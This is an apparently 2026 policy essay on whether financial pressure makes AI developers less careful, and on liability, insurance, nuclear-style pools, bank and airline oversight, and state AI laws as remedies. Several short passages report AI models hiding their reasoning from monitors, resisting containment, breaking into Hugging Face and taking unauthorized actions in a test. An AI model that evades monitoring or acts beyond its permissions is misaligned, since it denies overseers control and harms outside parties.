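The leaders of these companies may also differ in how much they worry about AI. In 2023, long before OpenAI's recent trouble with sales, Sam Altman said he wasn't taking the company public because he might have to make "a very strange decision" that investors would dislike (Shin, 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay in September 2026 urging developers to slow down. His concern could help explain why Anthropic scores well on safety whether or not it is making money.

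Leaders who worry about AI risk don't always run careful companies, though. Elon Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade and publicly backed Amodei's proposal, but xAI has one of the lowest scores in the index. Altman said in August 2026 that OpenAI "clearly had some missteps," according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026).

Competition affects companies with very different finances. OpenAI has used "code red" periods, in which staff drop other work to catch up with a rival. Fortune reports that Google has done the same and that Meta has had even more extreme "lockdowns." A profitable, established company may not need a new model to survive, but its managers still don't want to fall behind.

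Government pressure could explain some of the caution. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend new models within days of their release. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. These delays are weak evidence of how a company behaves when it is free to choose.

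OpenAI's pauses were voluntary, but the company may have hoped to avoid stricter rules. Lawmakers were pressing developers to slow down, and one of the bills now before Congress would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*). However, President Trump had said in the week of the second pause that the US wouldn't be "putting on brakes," so OpenAI was in little danger of an immediate White House crackdown.

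### Caution as marketing

Skeptics think warnings about AI are partly advertising. When OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in the company's framework, it warned the public but also told customers that the model was very powerful. Nolan describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look more concerned about safety without slowing down so much that they lose customers.

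One way to judge a developer's caution is by what it gives up. The analyst Gil Luria doubted that investors would mind Anthropic's and OpenAI's calls for a slowdown, because neither company was offering to stop training models or buying computing power. Anthropic had spent most of the past year adding to its computing commitments, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026). The calls for a pause earlier in 2026 also required little of those who made them, because the pause would take effect only if developers in several countries, including China, agreed to stop at the same time.

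The actual pauses are harder to dismiss as advertising. OpenAI held back a finished model when it needed better sales. Anthropic had moved about 150 engineers from products to security since April, according to Nolan, when they could have been building things to sell. Anthropic was also slow to publicize its pause. In mid-August it was still arguing that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

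Marketing could still explain why a company makes an expensive decision. Businesses won't want agents that break into other companies' computers, so careful testing can win customers. In that case, a company that needs revenue has a financial reason to do more safety work, at least on dangers its customers can see. It has less reason to prevent harm to people who will never buy its products.

### Staff who doubt the models can be released

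*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

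Researchers and other employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, though these fears don't show that anyone has made such a decision. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

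The reported fears don't help much in comparing the companies. They come from both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose losses are very different, and Mills didn't report on unreleased models at Google or Meta. Staff at the profitable companies seem worried too. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way of slowing AI development if necessary.

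Some of the most worried employees have already left. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused them of "gambling with our lives." If worried employees are more likely to leave companies under financial pressure, interviews with the remaining staff could understate how worried employees at those companies have been. Nobody has published comparable figures on departures from safety teams.

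### What safety work doesn't reveal about risk

The Future of Life Institute warns that it can't always tell a company with poor safety work from one that publishes little, and that it has to assume companies' reports are truthful. It also can't see how well companies protect their models from theft. According to the reviewers, almost no company lets independent experts check its safety evaluations, and developers pay some of the outside testers who test their models.

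The incidents of summer 2026 show how little the grades can predict. OpenAI ranked first in the index for assessing risks, based on evidence up to June 3, and in July its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic had the highest overall score, but one of its models took unauthorized actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute.

The grades could still be right. OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the most capable models, which can do things that weaker models can't. Both companies also look for dangerous behavior and have disclosed some of what they found, which can make a careful company look worse, as recalls can.

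A developer can also do more safety work than a rival and still pose more risk, if its model is more powerful. Suppose one developer's model could do serious harm in 1,000 of the tasks people give it, and its safeguards prevent the harm in 95% of them. A rival's weaker model could do serious harm in only 40 tasks, but has no safeguards. The first developer would deserve a much better grade for its safety work, but its model would cause serious harm 50 times, compared with 40 for the rival's.

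Delaying a release doesn't remove the danger, because the models that broke into Hugging Face hadn't been released. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished their work only after OpenAI's staff had been using the model widely for some time. A company could therefore look patient to the public while taking its biggest risks internally. A company short of money would have the same reason as any other to use its strongest model internally, which is to build the next one faster.

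## Can liability and insurance correct the incentive?

The standard remedies for companies that can't pay for the harm they cause either put more of the owners' money at stake or make someone richer responsible.

In the earlier example, a company with $100 million skipped a $4 million precaution that would have halved its 2% chance of a $1 billion accident, because the precaution would have cut the company's own expected loss by only $1 million. The table shows how several remedies would change that calculation under strict liability.

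| Remedy | What the precaution saves | Worth $4 million? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | No |
| The company must hold $500 million in assets | $5 million | Yes |
| It must post a $400 million bond on top of its own $100 million | $5 million | Yes |
| It must insure for $1 billion, and the insurer checks for the precaution | $10 million | Yes |
| It must insure for $1 billion, and the insurer doesn't check | Nothing | No |
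| Shareholders must pay up to another $100 million | $2 million | No |
| A parent with $20 billion must pay what the company can't | $10 million | Yes |

### Minimum assets and bonds

A minimum-asset rule keeps a company out of a dangerous business until its owners have enough to lose. It also keeps out small companies that would have been careful. A company can meet the rule when it opens and then lose the money, or its owners can take the money out, as Purdue Pharma's owners did before its bankruptcy. If regulators count software or patents at the value investors put on them, an accident could wipe out much of the required amount.

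A bond is harder to avoid, because the company deposits the money in advance and forfeits it if it causes harm. Without one, a bankrupt company may not pay in full for the harm it caused. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) lists three chemical and mining companies from which the US government claimed $4.8 billion, $3.6 billion and $2.1 billion to clean up toxic sites. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of each claim.

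Bonds are expensive, though. If investors could earn 5 percentage points more elsewhere, a $400 million deposit would cost them $20 million a year, five times the price of the precaution. A regulator that knew which precaution was missing could require it at much lower cost. The company might also pay a guarantor to post the bond, but then the incentive would depend on how closely the guarantor monitors the company's safety.

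Both remedies could also lead a cash-poor start-up to take more risk. The owners would have more to lose, but the company would run out of money sooner because it couldn't spend the reserved cash on engineers. In the shipping example, a start-up launched early because it needed its next funding round, and a bigger deposit would make it need that round sooner.

### Compulsory insurance

Ignoring the insurer's own costs, $1 billion of cover should cost $20 million without the precaution and $10 million with it. If the insurer can tell whether the company has taken the precaution, the company saves $10 million in premiums by spending $4 million on it. If the insurer can't tell, it charges the same premium either way, and the company no longer loses even its own $100 million in an accident. Making the company pay the first $100 million would only restore its original weak incentive. Compulsory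 insurance can therefore compensate victims without preventing accidents.

Insurers have sometimes been good at checking safety. American fire insurers founded the association that drafts model fire codes, and car insurers pay for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crash tests. Insurers that cover hacking have a worse record, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the think tank CSIS. The paper cites work by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that these insurers competed on price, asked little about customers' security, and may have encouraged more attacks by paying ransoms.

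An insurance requirement becomes a ban if no insurer will sell the required cover. If cover is available, a company can look for a cheap policy full of exclusions or set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive does not increase what the parent can lose unless it has outside money or passes some of the risk to other insurers.

### Making parents and investors pay

A rich company can also put its most dangerous work into a subsidiary with so few assets that it is judgment-proof. Some regional US courts had been making parent companies pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's toxic sites if they controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. In 1998 the Supreme Court reduced this risk for parents by ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had itself run the polluting facility.

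The ruling changed little in regions whose courts already took the narrower view, so those regions serve as a comparison group. The published version of the study, Akey and Appel (2021), found that subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% where parents gained protection. The working version covers 6,953 parent companies and measures ground pollution, such as landfill waste, over the five years after the ruling. It compares plants with others that had the same parent, and with others that used the same chemicals.

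The plants made pollution-reducing changes to their equipment and processes 15% to 17% less often, and they weren't producing more. The increase in pollution was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's theory predicts, since a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. It also came mainly from plants whose parents were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. Akey and Appel suggest these parents may have been saving money for more urgent needs.

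This is some of the best evidence that limited liability affects people outside the company, because the court changed the rule for reasons unrelated to any one plant's finances. It also suggests that the effect is moderate, since most of the pollution would have happened anyway. The study measures pounds of chemicals, not harm to people.

Making parent companies liable has drawbacks. A parent might sell a risky unit to an owner with less money, or never start one. GM could have paid for almost any accident Cruise was likely to cause, but an independent Cruise would have had much less money.

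Lenders and shareholders are further from the decisions. A liable lender would have a reason to check a company's safety as well as its finances, but it would charge more and might refuse to lend to new companies. Until the 1930s, shareholders in many American banks had double liability, so they could lose their investment and then owe about as much again. In the table, double liability isn't enough to change the company's decision. Full liability would be enough, but a fund with shares in fifty start-ups would then have to watch all fifty closely, and small investors might stay away. Shareholders could also avoid this liability by holding their shares through companies with no other assets, or by selling them to someone who couldn't pay.

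### How nuclear insurance works

The United States has required nuclear power plants to carry accident cover since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The law also limits what their owners can owe, because Congress wanted private companies to build reactors. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the US nuclear regulator, gives the sums as of July 2025:

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
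|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers, for each reactor site | $500 million |
| Second | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Beyond that | Congress decides whether to provide more | No set amount |

The first three layers add up to about $16.3 billion. The owner of a site with one reactor pays an average of $1.1 million a year for its $500 million of private insurance. Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, so they don't have to set aside $15 billion in advance. These payments are "deferred premiums" under the statute, which OpenJurist reproduces.

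Suppose one reactor causes $10 billion of damage. Insurers pay the first $500 million. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that the owners of all large reactors split the rest equally, which comes to $100 million per reactor. The owner of the reactor that failed pays 1% of the total, the same as the owner of any other large reactor. A precaution that made this accident one percentage point less likely would be worth $100 million to the public but would save the reactor's owner only $1 million in liability.

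So the scheme is much better at paying victims than at rewarding care. Even a utility with $20 billion owes no more than about $166 million per reactor, so liability alone would lead it to behave like a far smaller company. It has other reasons to be careful, since an accident could destroy a reactor worth billions and the regulator can shut a plant down. Sharing the bill also gives each owner a reason to care how the others run their plants.

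The scheme worked on a small scale. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs, out of the $140 million then available in the first layer. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The other reactors' owners paid nothing, so the accident didn't test the second layer.

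### What AI companies can insure

Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than any one insurer could cover, and potentially more than the whole industry could (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company also said its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies list every danger they can think of in an S-1, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so these warnings aren't an estimate of how likely such an incident is. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the document treats harm to the public only as a possible cost to Anthropic.

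Insurance has already failed to cover much smaller sums. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025, though Semafor notes that the figure was disputed. That is about 0.2% of the $130 billion OpenAI reportedly has. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a copyright case, and its insurance didn't cover all of it, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). EconoFact says it is unclear how much of the settlement Anthropic is paying from its own funds.

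Businesses that use AI may lose cover too. In January 2026 the company that drafts standard American policies introduced optional wording that excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI from general liability insurance (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators to let them use AI exclusions, according to CSIS, and regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Insurers may not use the exclusions even if they are approved. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own.

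Other insurers have started to sell AI cover. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million, and AIUC requires customers to pass regular outside tests. Such cover could reward care, but the amounts are tiny compared with the harm a leading developer could cause. Insurers also normally rely on most customers not having accidents in the same year, and they worry that one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once.

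Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who study insurance law, think fears about uninsurable AI are exaggerated. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims and expect a specialized market to grow, as one did for hacking. They may well be right about losses like a chatbot giving a customer the wrong refund. But the hacking insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and it hasn't had to cover anything like the catastrophe in Anthropic's warning.

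A CSIS paper recommends preparing a version of the nuclear scheme for AI, with government money to back up the industry's own. It also recommends a system of outside audits, which its sponsor, Fathom, promotes. The paper cites an insurance-industry report suggesting that private cover could pay the first $500 million or so, and a pool funded by the industry could pay the next tens of billions. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory insurance on the nuclear model.

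The nuclear scheme would be difficult to copy. It covers 95 reactors in known places, while a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses, and lawyers could argue for years over which losses counted. Because there are only a few leading developers, each would pay a bigger share of a rival's disaster than a reactor owner does. That would give them a stronger reason to watch each other, but a careful developer might object to paying for a reckless one.

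Contracts also move some of the cost away from developers. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to what that customer paid over the previous 12 months, with an exception for copyright and similar claims. Under that limit, a customer that paid $200,000 and lost $50 million could recover up to 0.4% of its loss. Such terms don't bind outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for community defenses, but OpenAI had not agreed by the time CSIS wrote.

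### Raising the price of small accidents

In 2024 Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a way to make developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, when an AI system caused a small harm in a way that showed it could have caused an enormous one. Courts normally award such damages only for malicious or reckless behavior, but Weil would not require that in these cases. He would also make developers strictly liable and require them to carry insurance.

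In the earlier example, a precaution against a $10 trillion disaster was worth $1 billion to society but at most $30 million to the owners of a $300 billion company. Now suppose the same precaution would also make a $5 million accident ten percentage points less likely. If a court would add punitive damages *P* to that smaller accident, the precaution saves the owners, in millions of dollars,

30 + 0.10 × (5 + *P*).

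If the precaution costs $100 million, the owners will pay for it once *P* exceeds $695 million. To make them value the disaster at the full $1 billion, *P* would have to be $9.7 billion. The company could afford that, so the court could collect it, but the court couldn't collect $10 trillion.

*P* is hard to choose because a jury would have to estimate how much the carelessness had raised the chance of something that has never happened. Experts disagree widely about this. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan, while many others consider it negligible.

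American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and a $9.7 billion award would be 1,940 times the $5 million compensation. At nine times the compensation, *P* would be $45 million and the precaution would save the owners only $35 million, so they would skip it. The Court has sometimes considered potential as well as actual harm, which may leave room for larger awards.

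The proposal also works only if small accidents happen first, have the same causes as the large one, and become known. A developer facing a $9.7 billion award for a $5 million accident would have a strong reason to hide it or settle quietly. Cruise hid a much more serious accident when it had far less to lose. A start-up with $100 million couldn't pay such an award, so for small companies the judgment-proof problem would recur with smaller accidents. Compulsory insurance could help, but only if insurers were willing to cover punitive damages, and some states don't allow them to.

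Even so, Weil's idea is the only remedy here that could make a developer pay for part of the risk of harm that nobody could compensate. It would probably work best for dangers that give frequent, visible warnings, such as AI agents breaking into other companies' computers, but it would do little about a model that behaved well until it caused a disaster.

### How much harm can liability cover?

Liability works well for harm that a company can pay for and that victims can trace to it. For a lorry start-up with $100 million, that includes most single crashes, but not necessarily a fault across its whole fleet. Compulsory insurance could raise the amount of harm covered to several hundred million dollars if insurers inspected the lorries, and making a rich parent company liable could raise it into the billions.

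The largest AI developers can pay for billions of dollars of harm without insurance, so the exclusions affect their incentives less than those of the businesses they supply. For harm in the tens of billions, liability still gives them a strong reason to be careful, and an industry pool could help pay victims. Somewhere above $100 billion, payment starts to depend on what investors think the company is worth after the disaster. For trillions of dollars of harm, or so many deaths that few people are left to sue, only rules that apply before the accident or something like Weil's punitive damages can do much to make developers more careful.

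Losses matter most here because these limits change with a company's finances. If OpenAI could use all of its reported $130 billion, it could pay for $100 billion of harm today. After another year of burning $45 billion, it would have $85 billion, too little to cover that harm, unless it raised more. The lawsuits over Three Mile Island lasted 24 years, so what victims of an accident today can collect may depend on whether the company still has money long after its current funds would run out.

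## Should regulators watch a company's finances?

Regulators can act before a company hurts someone, whereas courts can make it pay only afterwards. If a shortage of money makes companies less careful, regulators could inspect them more closely when their money runs low. American aviation, nuclear and bank regulators already use financial information to decide which companies need attention, with mixed results.

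### Airlines in financial trouble

An American airline needs permission from the Department of Transportation, which checks its finances and managers, and from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an agency within the department that checks whether the airline can fly safely. Groff (2008) explains in *Oversight of Air Carriers Experiencing Financial Difficulty* that a new airline must show that it can cover its start-up costs and a quarter of its first year's operating costs. For the next five years, it must apply to the department before it adds aircraft or changes routes.

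The U.S. Department of Transportation's financial checks mainly protect customers' money. Spirit Airlines stopped flying on May 2, 2026, after two bankruptcies and failed talks over a $500 million government bailout, according to OPB's *Spirit Airlines ceases operations after escalating financial struggles* (2026). The department had been monitoring Spirit's finances, and its *DOT Consumer Advisory* (2026) advised passengers about cancelled flights.

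FAA inspectors look at an airline's finances for signs of danger. Since 2006 they have scored its financial stability from 1 to 10 by checking whether it is postponing discretionary spending such as training, selling assets such as spare parts, or losing valuable suppliers.

| Warning signs | Score |
|---|---|
| All three | 1–2 |
| Two | 3–5 |
| One | 6–7 |
| None | 8–9 |
| None, and the airline is financially stable | 10 |

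Inspectors add this score to others, such as one for the state of the workforce. If the total is low enough, they must start a formal review of the airline's risks, which can lead to more inspections. The FAA's *Evaluation of a Certificate Holder’s Management of Significant Changes* (2020) updated the financial scoring and a similar tool for airlines that are growing or shrinking quickly. An airline could lose money for years without showing any of the three warning signs, because those signs concern what an airline does when money is short.

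The FAA introduced the scores after a critical audit. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Safety Oversight of an Air Carrier Industry in Transition* (2005) examined five large airlines that had all made record losses and were making similar cuts. Inspectors had increased their surveillance only at the three that were in or near bankruptcy. The FAA's database did not list one airline as bankrupt for six of the seven months it had been in bankruptcy.

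Inspectors also lacked the time to act on what they knew. In the 2003 financial year, they missed 26% of their planned inspections at the five airlines, and more than half of the missed inspections were in areas where they had already identified risks. At one struggling airline, they missed some checks on mechanics' qualifications. They later found that staff had been repairing parts, or approving repairs, without the right qualifications for at least ten months. Some inspectors told the auditors they were reluctant to record new risks because that would create more inspections than they could finish in a year.

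A crash in December 2005 showed that regulators can fail to act on a financial warning. A seaplane operated by Chalk's Ocean Airways lost a wing near Miami because the airline had not properly repaired cracks in it, and all 20 people on board died. Before the crash, an analyst at the Department of Transportation had learned that Chalk's was cancelling flights for maintenance and had asked the airline's FAA inspector about it. But the analyst put off a decision, partly because another company might buy the airline, and the FAA didn't change its inspections. According to Groff, the FAA's guidance suggested that it should have changed them, given the airline's finances and staff turnover.

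Nobody seems to have measured whether the scores prevent accidents. Groff found the research on airline finances too contradictory to identify a reliable financial warning of safety problems. One study of Canadian airlines found more accidents at small airlines when they were more profitable. The FAA once tried to keep a list of "distressed carriers" but found it couldn't defend its ratings. Supervision may help, since Rose thought FAA inspections might explain why profits had no clear link to accidents at the largest airlines. The five airlines in the audit also had no fatal crash for more than three years while the large airlines together lost $37.2 billion.

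### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks a company's finances before letting it run a reactor. To get a license under rules from 1968, an applicant must show "reasonable assurance" that it can obtain the money it needs, according to the NRC. The agency repeats the review when a plant changes owners, and it can order an extra one if circumstances warrant.

The NRC exempts electric utilities from much of this because, according to Federal Register (2004), the authorities who set a utility's prices are expected to let it charge enough to run its plants safely. Owners that sell electricity at market prices have no such guarantee, so they face stricter reviews.

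The exemption for utilities may be misplaced. In 1996 an NRC team inspected Maine Yankee, a plant owned by utilities, and blamed some of its problems on pressure to produce cheap electricity. NRC staff cited the inspection when they considered how competition might affect safety (NRC 1998). Hausman found that safety did not get worse when utilities sold reactors to owners that depended on market prices.

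The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has observed that the link between its financial requirements and safety is "weak to non-existent," according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, a research group at George Washington University. The commission has still kept financial requirements in its rules for new types of reactor.

### Banks that run short of capital

In 1991, after the savings and loan crisis, Congress required bank regulators to act in steps as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what the owners would have left if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts. Regulators use several measures of it, and the simplest compares capital with the bank's total assets:

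| Capital as a share of assets | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | No extra restrictions |
| 4% to 5% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| 3% to 4% | It must submit a plan to raise capital, limit its growth and generally stop paying dividends |
| Above 2% but below 3% | Regulators can make it sell shares, replace its managers or merge |
| 2% or less | Regulators must usually take it over within 90 days |

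The steps give regulators less discretion to let insolvent lenders stay open and gamble, as they did with hundreds in the 1980s. A study by Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found that banks raised their capital after the law passed, without taking more credit risk to compensate.

The steps worked less well in the financial crisis. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported on the banks that had gone through the process for lack of capital since 2008 and then failed. Every one of them had cost the deposit insurance fund money, and the losses were about as large a share of the banks' assets as at failed banks that had never gone through the process. One reason is that a bank's accounts may not show a loss until long after the bank made the bad loan. Silicon Valley Bank was still above the 5% line when it collapsed in March 2023.

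A bank's capital is a sensible trigger for regulatory action because it measures what the owners have to lose, as a company's assets do in Shavell's model. A driverless-lorry start-up has no equally useful figure. Most of its value is in a product it has yet to deliver, and how long it can keep operating depends on whether investors will give it more money.

### What current AI rules look at

Three American states have passed similar laws for developers of advanced AI models, and the White House has a voluntary agreement with six companies.

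| Rule | Starts | Who has the heaviest duties | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in revenue | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same, with an extra test of computing costs | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, and 2028 for audits | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in revenue | Every year |
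| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | The six signatories | Hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 |

The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York also requires the computing to have cost more than $100 million. As chips improve, that condition could exempt more models. If a chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations per second and cost $3 an hour to rent, training a model at the threshold would take about 28 million chip-hours and cost $83 million. At that price, a model slightly above the threshold would be covered in California but not in New York.

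A developer above the revenue threshold must publish a safety framework and follow it. In Illinois, this duty and annual audits both start in 2028, according to Wilson Sonsini. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in the US to require outside audits of large AI developers. The fines are small for these companies. Greenberg Traurig puts the Illinois maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

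Under these laws, a company's duties don't depend on its losses, runway or financial distress. OpenAI and Anthropic have the same duties as Google, because all three have far more than $500 million in revenue.

However, the revenue threshold excludes heavily funded companies with few sales. The start-up Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. Suppose a similar company raises $5 billion in 2027, trains a model above the computing threshold and has revenue of only $100 million that year. Because the laws use the previous calendar year's revenue, the company would not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor in 2028, even if its sales jumped to $2 billion that year. Those duties would start in 2029.

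The company would still have some duties. California's law requires all developers of such models, whatever their revenue, to publish a "transparency report" about each new one (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them.

The gap affects independent start-ups more than units of rich companies. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, including any company that controls it. A new AI unit of Alphabet or Amazon with no sales would therefore have the heavier duties immediately, while a start-up doing the same work with six months of cash left would have only the lighter ones.

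Lawmakers could close the gap by setting thresholds for spending or computing power instead of revenue. One Illinois General Assembly bill would define a developer as one that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations or $100 million of computing, regardless of revenue. This could burden a university or a small company, but only one that could afford to train such a model.

The White House accord applies only to SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It calls for controls on dangerous behavior, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. They also said they would aim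 to have a board committee review their compliance by that date.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord creates no legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. It also has no provision for a signatory running short of money.

### Five options and three objections

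Lawmakers could ask companies to report how long their cash will last, inspect them before they raise money, protect their safety budgets, encourage employees to report problems, or require approval before release. Critics could object that these measures favor incumbents, miss profitable companies that are careless, or cause weak companies to fail.

| Option | Favors incumbents? | Misses careless profitable companies? | Could hasten failure? |
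|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential runway reports | Slightly | Yes | Yes, if they leak |
| Inspection before funding rounds and listings | Yes | Mostly | Yes, if it delays the money |
| Protected safety budget | Somewhat | Partly | Yes, by tying up cash |
| Whistleblower channels | No | No | Rarely |
| Approval before release | Yes | No | Yes, through delay |

### Reporting runway

A company could regularly tell its regulator how much cash it has, how fast it is spending it and what payments it has promised to make. This would cost little, because any company that raises money already has these figures. But regulators would need to set a standard method, because figures based on past spending can differ greatly from those based on planned spending, as they did for OpenAI in 2025.

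A shortage of cash would be a weak guide to where inspectors should go. Suppose 20 out of 100 similar companies are short of cash and injure people 12% more often than the others, which is about the largest effect Cohn and Wardlaw estimated. Those 20 companies would cause 22% of the injuries. An inspector who visited only them would do little better than one who picked 20 at random. Even if a shortage of cash doubled the injury rate, two-thirds of the injuries would happen at the other 80.

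Runway reports would be more useful for deciding what to ask a company. If a robotaxi company had eight months of cash left, its regulator could ask whether it had shortened any tests or removed any safety drivers since its last report. The FAA's warning signs similarly help inspectors find where an airline has cut spending.

The reports would have to stay secret. On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had taken a large loss and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that. A start-up has no depositors, but if its reports became public, its suppliers might demand cash and its best engineers might leave. Bank regulators publish the number of banks they consider problems without naming them, but in an industry with only six companies, people could easily guess which ones were counted.

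### Inspecting before the money arrives

Inspections before a funding round would take place when a company has the strongest reason to make its product look ready. They might have caught Uber's delayed braking before its chief executive's planned visit, but only if the rule also required inspections before internal deadlines. A rule that covered only share sales would miss profitable companies rushing to launch a product and divisions funded by a rich parent company.

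The main drawback of an inspection is delay. The hypothetical lorry start-up has enough cash for six months, so it would spend a third of it during a two-month inspection. Inspectors could reduce this harm by working while the company negotiates with investors and by agreeing to a firm deadline. But the FAA's missed inspections show that an understaffed agency may not meet that deadline.

An inspection might help a careful start-up such as Starsky, whose safety work investors couldn't recognize, if investors could see the results. If a trustworthy report made them more willing to fund a late launch, the start-up in the shipping example might wait. Investors might still prefer a company with a more impressive demonstration.

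Regulators don't need a financial trigger to inspect a profitable company. In March 2024, the FAA increased its oversight of United Airlines after a series of safety incidents and warned that it might delay some of the airline's future projects, according to Skift (2024). United had made a $2.6 billion profit the year before. However, airlines have frequent minor incidents that can serve as a warning, whereas an AI developer's first visible incident could be serious.

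### Protecting the safety budget

Regulators could require a company to set aside money that it can spend only on safety. The amount shouldn't depend on revenue. For a developer with $50 million in revenue and $2 billion in costs, 5% of revenue would be $2.5 million, while 5% of costs would be $100 million.

Such a rule would have done little to prevent the failures at Uber and Cruise, which had enough money for the safeguards they neglected. Managers could also relabel ordinary engineering as safety work. Like a bond, the reserved money would shorten a cash-poor company's runway unless the company already planned to spend it on safety.

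The case is stronger for requiring companies to set aside money that will be needed if they fail. At Synapse, a reserve to pay a few people to keep working on the records for three months could have helped customers get their savings back sooner. The NRC already requires reactor owners to provide for the cost of dismantling their plants, partly so that the money is available if the owner fails.

### Hearing from employees

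Employees often know about a problem long before a regulator does. Any of the Cruise employees who knew about the dragging could have told California's DMV. Employees can also explain why a company skipped a test, which a regulator can't learn from its accounts.

California and Illinois both protect AI employees who raise safety concerns and require large developers to provide a confidential way to report them. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists these measures among the main features of the Illinois law. They don't depend on whether a company is profitable, so they work equally well at profitable and loss-making companies above the revenue threshold.

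California's AI law gives whistleblowers narrow protection, mainly covering reports of violations of the law itself or of catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. An engineer who reports that a manager cancelled a month of testing before a funding round might not be able to show that the danger was that great. Other employment laws may help, but an engineer who is unsure of being protected may say nothing.

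Employees may also stay quiet for financial reasons. A start-up often pays its staff partly in shares, so someone who reports a dangerous product could wipe out most of their savings. An anonymous channel protects their job but not the value of their shares. A regulator could offer rewards, as the US securities regulator does for tips that lead to large penalties, though the small fines under the state AI laws would fund only small ones.

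### Approval before release

Requiring approval before release would apply the same safety test to Anthropic and Google, whatever their finances. It would also stop a company from gaining an advantage by skipping the test. Drug companies already need approval before they can sell a drug, and investors still fund many small ones that won't have a product to sell for years.

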